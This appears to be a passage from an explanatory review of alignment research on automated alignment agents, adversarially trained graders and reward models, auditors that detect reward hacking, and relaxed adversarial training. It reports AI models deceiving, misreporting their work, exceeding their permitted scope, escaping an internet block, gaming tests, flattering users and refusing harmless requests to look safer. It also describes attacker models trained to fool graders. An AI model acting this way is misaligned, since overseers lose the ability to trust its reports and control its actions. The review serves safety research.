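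Methods that did better on the benchmarks did not always do better in the audits. On deception, the average Petri score, where 10 is the worst, fell from 7.5 before training to 5.4 with a method from the middle of the ranking and 5.7 with the winning method. On prompt injection, it fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with the middle method and 2.1 with the winner. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, so they can't say whether the gains level off.

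The researchers also had to guard against models that look safer because they refuse more. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents worked on ten safety problems together. The highest-scoring candidate reached 48 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best acceptable candidate reached about 22.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* emphasises that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed only 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

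In a test closer to current practice, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the search for training data had optimised the same kind of audit that produced this score, so the score is weaker evidence of generalisation than the results on held-out benchmarks. The study also does not establish whether any of the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage at which reward-seeking grew in o3.

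### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of its authority

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on reporting its work to users.

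According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was less prone to stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls model laziness. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The two aims conflict when the permitted route is blocked. In some cases, the model used outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

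This resembles the overreach of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had become much harder to hijack through injected prompts. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as an improvement on Sol in both respects, so progress on staying within limits can evidently reverse from one release to the next. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause, which is unknown, and nothing published links the regression to adversarial training. In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access. OpenAI says that agent was a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

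OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits of the models behind a series of cybersecurity incidents had not warned of misalignment this severe. It could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had decreased in its released models over time, and suspects that updated training environments caused the decrease.

Anthropic has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that no permitted action can solve. This is a distinguishing situation for a model that tries to finish by any means. Anthropic (2026) also searched more widely that summer, running simulations to find serious agentic misbehaviour in frontier models from six developers. Developers could train on whatever such searches find, but given the experience with near-copies of the blackmail test, they would need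 to keep some kinds of situation out of training entirely to learn whether the model had changed more broadly.

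## Robust graders: a proposal for cases without ground truth

No matter how developers find a distinguishing situation, someone or something has to judge what the agent did in it. A program could do this in the mazes, but nobody can write one for most of the work people want from capable agents. The AI researcher Stephen McAleer has proposed adversarially training the grader, then using it to train the agents. Most of the evidence on this idea concerns a grader's resistance to attack, but one study also tests whether a grader that has learned to spot one kind of cheating can spot another.

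### Training the grader against an adversary

Noam Brown of OpenAI presented the proposal on McAleer's behalf at a workshop that FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, held on 23 April 2025 (FAR.AI, *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). Brown (2025) describes the method in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* as a game between two models.

1. The generator works on a task and tries to produce a record of its actions that the other model will misjudge.
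2. The discriminator decides whether the record shows hacking (cheating on the task) or legitimate work.
3. A reliable check, the ground truth, shows whether the discriminator was right.
4. Training rewards the discriminator for correct verdicts and the generator for causing wrong ones.
5. After a great many rounds, developers use the discriminator to grade agents during their own reinforcement learning, and to monitor them in use.

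The game has the same form as adversarial training for image classifiers:

$$\min_{D}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim G}\big[\ell(D(\tau),h(\tau))\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a record produced by the generator $G$, $D(\tau)$ is the discriminator's verdict, and $h(\tau)$ is the true answer. The loss $\ell$ is high when $D(\tau)$ and $h(\tau)$ disagree.

McAleer wants developers to use as much compute for alignment as they use for large reinforcement learning runs, and to do the alignment work during those runs. He argues that a little safety training at the end is not enough, because a model may learn to recognise the safety tasks and behave well only on them. He also expects capable agents to outwit any smaller model that monitors them. If agents improve with compute and alignment methods don't, the methods will fall further behind.

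Brown agrees that more capable agents make alignment much harder, but disagrees with McAleer on two points. He thinks heavy reinforcement learning amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking, and doubts that it creates a fundamentally different one. He also thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is the easier task.

Later events support the concern about scale but do not settle either disagreement. In the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, the model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about what the grader would reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a researcher's essay, argues that reward hacking has become substantially worse and more sophisticated as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. This claim is one observer's judgment rather than a measurement, and it is equally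 consistent with McAleer's view and with Brown's view that an old problem has been amplified.

### A coding agent that also gives advice

Suppose a research team asks an agent to write a function that converts dates between formats and to recommend which of two experiments to run next.

On the coding task, the generator might cheat by storing the answers to the visible tests. The developers can run its function on a thousand fresh dates, compare the results with a trusted converter, and check whether the generator edited the tests. If the generator disguises the stored answers as a table that speeds up the program, the discriminator may accept them at first, but the fresh dates reveal the mistake and the discriminator learns from it.

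On the advice task, the generator might argue confidently for whichever experiment the team already prefers. The team will probably run only one experiment, so it will never learn what the other would have shown. Good advice can also lead to a disappointing result. Nobody can therefore tell the discriminator whether the generator has fooled it, which means the third step of the game is missing.

Brown says the limitation of this approach is that a discriminator may become very robust on tasks with a ground truth but remain unreliable on tasks without one. Developers would be relying on its skill to transfer. McAleer therefore treats adversarial training as separate from scalable oversight, his term for methods such as debate that do not rely on a ground truth.

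### Where the grader's errors enter training

A team that has no ground truth for advice could instead use a fallible judge, such as another language model. The judge's errors would then affect training in two ways.

If the judge approves bad advice, the agent is rewarded for it and learns to give more. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) points out that when one model provides the feedback for training another, exploiting the first model's weaknesses becomes part of the second's training objective. The agent needn't intend any deception, since the ordinary training algorithm moves it towards whatever scores well.

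If the judge rejects good advice, an adversary looking for the agent's failures gets credit for a failure that never happened. These false alarms matter more as the agent improves. Let $f$ be the share of situations in which the agent really fails, and $e$ the share of its good responses that the judge wrongly rejects. If the judge catches every real failure and the adversary searches at random, the share of its reported failures that are really the judge's mistakes is

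$$\frac{e(1-f)}{f+e(1-f)}.$$

If $e$ is 1% and the agent fails 20% of the time, about 4% of the reports are mistaken. Once the agent fails only 0.1% of the time, 91% are mistaken. Training on those reports teaches the agent to avoid good answers that the judge reports as failures.

A stronger adversary searches where reward is easiest to find, and it gets the same reward for exploiting a mistake by the judge as for exposing a fault in the agent. If the agent's remaining faults are rare and the judge's are common, more search will mainly find the judge's. OpenAI saw something like this when an attacker won by getting a grader to count Chinese characters as forbidden pictograms.

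One reply is that a grader only has to be right about the responses the current agent is likely to give, and people can keep correcting it as the agent changes. This is a good answer for ordinary training on tasks that people can judge. It is weaker here because the adversary is meant to lead the agent into unusual situations, and because people may be unable to correct a grader of research advice.

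### Reward models that have faced an attacker

Researchers have tried adversarial training on reward models, graders that learn from human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that a reward model overrates. They credit the basic idea to a 2016 proposal to search for responses on which reward models and human annotators disagree. Nobody had implemented that proposal because it would need so much human labour.

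Their method, Adv-RM, replaces the annotators with a second reward model. The attacker's reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y),$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second one. This applies only if $R_1$ is above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt, and otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. With $\lambda=10$, a response that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the other model earns 21, while one that scores 1 from both earns −9. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes.

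Three leading reward models had odd weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt, another to responses with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to responses without punctuation. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored the attacker's response higher than an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. With human judges, 79% to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the reward model.

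The attacks' measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. For one reward model, it was 83% according to human judges, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks also fool the model judges. A developer who used Llama 405B as the ground truth would have missed most of the failures that people saw.

For the defence, the researchers added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. When they used the hardened reward model to train a language model, the language model improved for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began as it did with an ordinary reward model. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared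 with 224 for ordinary training.

This went better than the defence of the Go programs, which lost to new adversaries after nine rounds. But every round used the same kind of attack, which finds an error only if the two reward models score the response differently. If both score confident research advice too highly, the attacker gets no reward for producing it. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks also made the results worse, and the researchers suspect the attacks were too similar.

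There is little evidence on whether stronger adversaries produce better graders. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models adversarially trained at medium and high strength with an ordinary reward model. Policies trained with either adversarial reward model drifted less from their starting point than policies trained with the ordinary one, and a language-model judge preferred them. The judge's preferences did not differ significantly between the two strengths, and the high-strength reward model did worse than the ordinary one on held-out comparisons. Two strengths are too few for a scaling curve, but these results give no sign that graders keep improving as the adversary gets stronger.

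### Does the ability to spot cheating transfer?

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to McAleer's proposal in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They kept a reward model fixed and trained a second model, the hacker, to earn high scores from it without being detected. They trained a third model, the auditor, to tell the hacker's responses from genuine ones using the reward model's internal activations instead of the responses themselves.

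The researchers needed examples of cheating to train the auditor, and some of the hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. They selected examples with a score

$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ measures how far the hacker's response outscores the one that people preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ measures whether the activations for the hacker's response differ from those for the rejected one in the same direction as the activations for the preferred one do. Suppose the rejected response scores 0.2, the preferred one 0.6 and the hacker's 1.0, so that $G=1$. If $C$ is 0.1, $S$ is 0.9 and the response looks like cheating, whereas if $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.1.

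The finished auditor then adjusts the reward in the training of a new model:

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

$A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how much doubt reduces the reward. With $\gamma=2$, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.73 if $A$ is 0.9 and to 0.04 if $A$ is 0.2.

The team tested three kinds of cheating: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding answers, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming in Llama-3.1-8B from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the auditor, the rate was 18.4%, and the model also solved slightly more problems correctly. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses, without an auditor, left the rate at 32.3%. Optimisation can select very strongly for a grader's mistakes. Among the coding responses with very high rewards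 that the team verified, 303 were exploits and only 2 were genuine.

They tested transfer by training an auditor on one kind of cheating and using it against the others. The second column gives the auditor's AUC on code gaming, which is the probability that it rates a random genuine response above a random exploit (0.5 is chance). The other columns show how a model behaved after training with that auditor.

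| Auditor's training | AUC on code gaming | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | – | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 0.55 | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 0.84 | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

An auditor trained on either sycophancy or length worked well on the other. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, with an AUC of at most 0.62. Transfer from code gaming matters most for the proposal, because developers can check code and would like to use the resulting grader to judge advice. The auditor trained on code gaming still reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%, about half the reduction achieved by an auditor trained on sycophancy. But in the main experiments with Llama-2-7B, a standard penalty for straying from the starting model cut sycophancy by a similar amount without an auditor,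 from 71.8% to 57.6%. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from weaker optimisation of the flawed reward.

Bad behaviour transferred more easily across the same boundary. A model rewarded only for gaming code also became more sycophantic, and its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

Researchers can check the truth in all three domains, so the study doesn't test transfer to tasks where nobody can. It suggests that a grader can learn with less ground truth than McAleer's game requires, since an auditor trained on examples selected by $S$ did as well as one trained on verified exploits. But the selection still treats human preferences as correct, so Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data, such as bad advice that people like.

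### Describing a situation that nobody can produce

Even a perfect grader can only judge the situations put in front of it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, illustrated this problem in a 2018 essay on worst-case performance by supposing that finding the $N$th failure of a system takes $2^N$ seconds. The twentieth failure would then take 12 days to find and the thirtieth 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training process, so it would eventually produce failures that the adversary had not reached. Christiano was still hopeful, partly because he wanted to rule out only failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad.

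Christiano's answer was to make the adversary's task easier, and Evan Hubinger developed the idea in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. An adversary that cannot produce a dangerous input may still be able to describe one. Hubinger takes an example from Christiano, the very large number RSA-2048, whose factors nobody knows. A deceptive model could decide to misbehave only when it sees those factors. No adversary can put them in a prompt, but it can easily describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". (Latent adversarial training, which alters a model's activations, is another way round the search for inputs.)

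An overseer then estimates how much each description $\alpha$ contributes to the risk, and the largest contribution serves as an estimate of the whole:

$$\Pr[\text{unacceptable}]\approx\max_{\alpha}\;\Pr[\alpha]\cdot\Pr[\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha].$$

If one input in 1,000 will fit a description and the model would misbehave on half of those, the estimate is 0.0005. Ten unrelated failures of that size would raise the total risk to about 0.005, but the estimate would stay at 0.0005 unless one description covered several of them. Training penalises the model according to this estimate. Each part of the procedure depends on a strong assumption.

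| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The adversary describes a situation | Every unacceptable model has a plausible failure that is not too hard to describe |
| The overseer estimates both probabilities | Its estimates are accurate even for inputs that nobody can produce |
| Training lowers the estimated risk | Some acceptable model is not too hard to find and can convince the overseer that it is acceptable |
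| The process repeats | The overseer stays reliable, although it consists of people assisted by the model in training |

Hubinger considers the third assumption the most critical. The overseer should be uncertain by default, so a good model has to be transparent enough to remove that uncertainty. He concludes that the approach has little chance of working without much better tools for looking inside models.

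Descriptions also help little with a model that fails at random. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably for $m$ steps of training and will take $n$ similar steps in use. If we considered all failure rates equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in use is $n/(m+n+1)$. If $m$ and $n$ are both one million, this chance is about 50%.

### Does the method depend on eliciting latent knowledge?

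An overseer who cannot produce a situation has to rely on a prediction of what the model would do in it. Some people conclude that adversarial training against goal misgeneralisation is at least as hard as another open problem. They argue this by imagining the following procedure.

1. Some situations are too dangerous to stage, because the system might do real damage if it failed.
2. Developers therefore train a predictor to forecast what the system would do in them.
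3. A grader examines the forecast for signs that the system is pursuing the wrong goal.
4. Training penalises the system for any signs the grader finds, and the process repeats.

The grader sees only the forecast, so if the predictor leaves out the evidence of a wrong goal, training will hide the failure without fixing it. Developers therefore need a predictor that reports the information it has. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center described in a technical report.

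*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why ordinary training does not solve it. Whenever the questioner is right, "tell the truth" and "tell the questioner what they believe" produce the same answers and earn the same reward. The second is thus a proxy goal, and the two goals produce different answers only on questions that the questioner would get wrong, which are the questions developers wanted the predictor for.

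The claim that dangerous situations cannot be staged is true of some but not most. Developers can give an agent simulated tools or a fictional company, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do, although a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Distinguishing situations also don't have to be dangerous, and a few harmless ones greatly reduced misgeneralisation in CoinRun. The claim is therefore a stronger argument against guaranteeing robustness in every possible situation than against hoping for a large improvement.

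Some forecasts are also harder to grade than others. If a forecast lists the commands an agent would run, a program can check whether they include deleting a backup. If the forecast is research advice, the grader faces the same problem as before, even if the predictor is perfectly honest.

The hardest premise to answer is that the predictor must be trusted. Developers could train a separate model to forecast the agent's actions, reward it only for accuracy, and compare its forecasts with what the agent does in safe situations. This predictor would have no obvious incentive to conceal anything. But its accuracy in dangerous situations would again depend on transfer, and an accurate record of the agent's actions may not show why the agent took them or whether it has misled its observers.

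Another option is to train models to report their own deception. *Sam Marks's Shortform* discusses three papers on this approach and describes two ways it might work. Training might correct the lies a model would otherwise tell, or it might create a separate channel in which the model is always honest, much as reasoning models often reveal in their written reasoning that they are about to cheat. Developers would still need cases in which they know the truth, to train and test this reporting.

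These replies narrow the argument without refuting it. The argument shows that one procedure depends on a trustworthy predictor, not that every form of adversarial training does. The problem may also be solvable. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which posed it, said there was little reason yet to believe it was insurmountable, though the paper also expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022.

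Graders can also get help from other models. For the research team's advice, one assistant could check that the cited papers exist and support the claims, another could rerun the calculations, and a third could argue for the experiment that the agent rejected. Each check gives part of the advice a ground truth, and a robust grader is most likely to work where there is one. Someone would still have to judge which experiment was worth running, and the assistants might miss the same errors as the agent, just as two reward models can overrate the same response.
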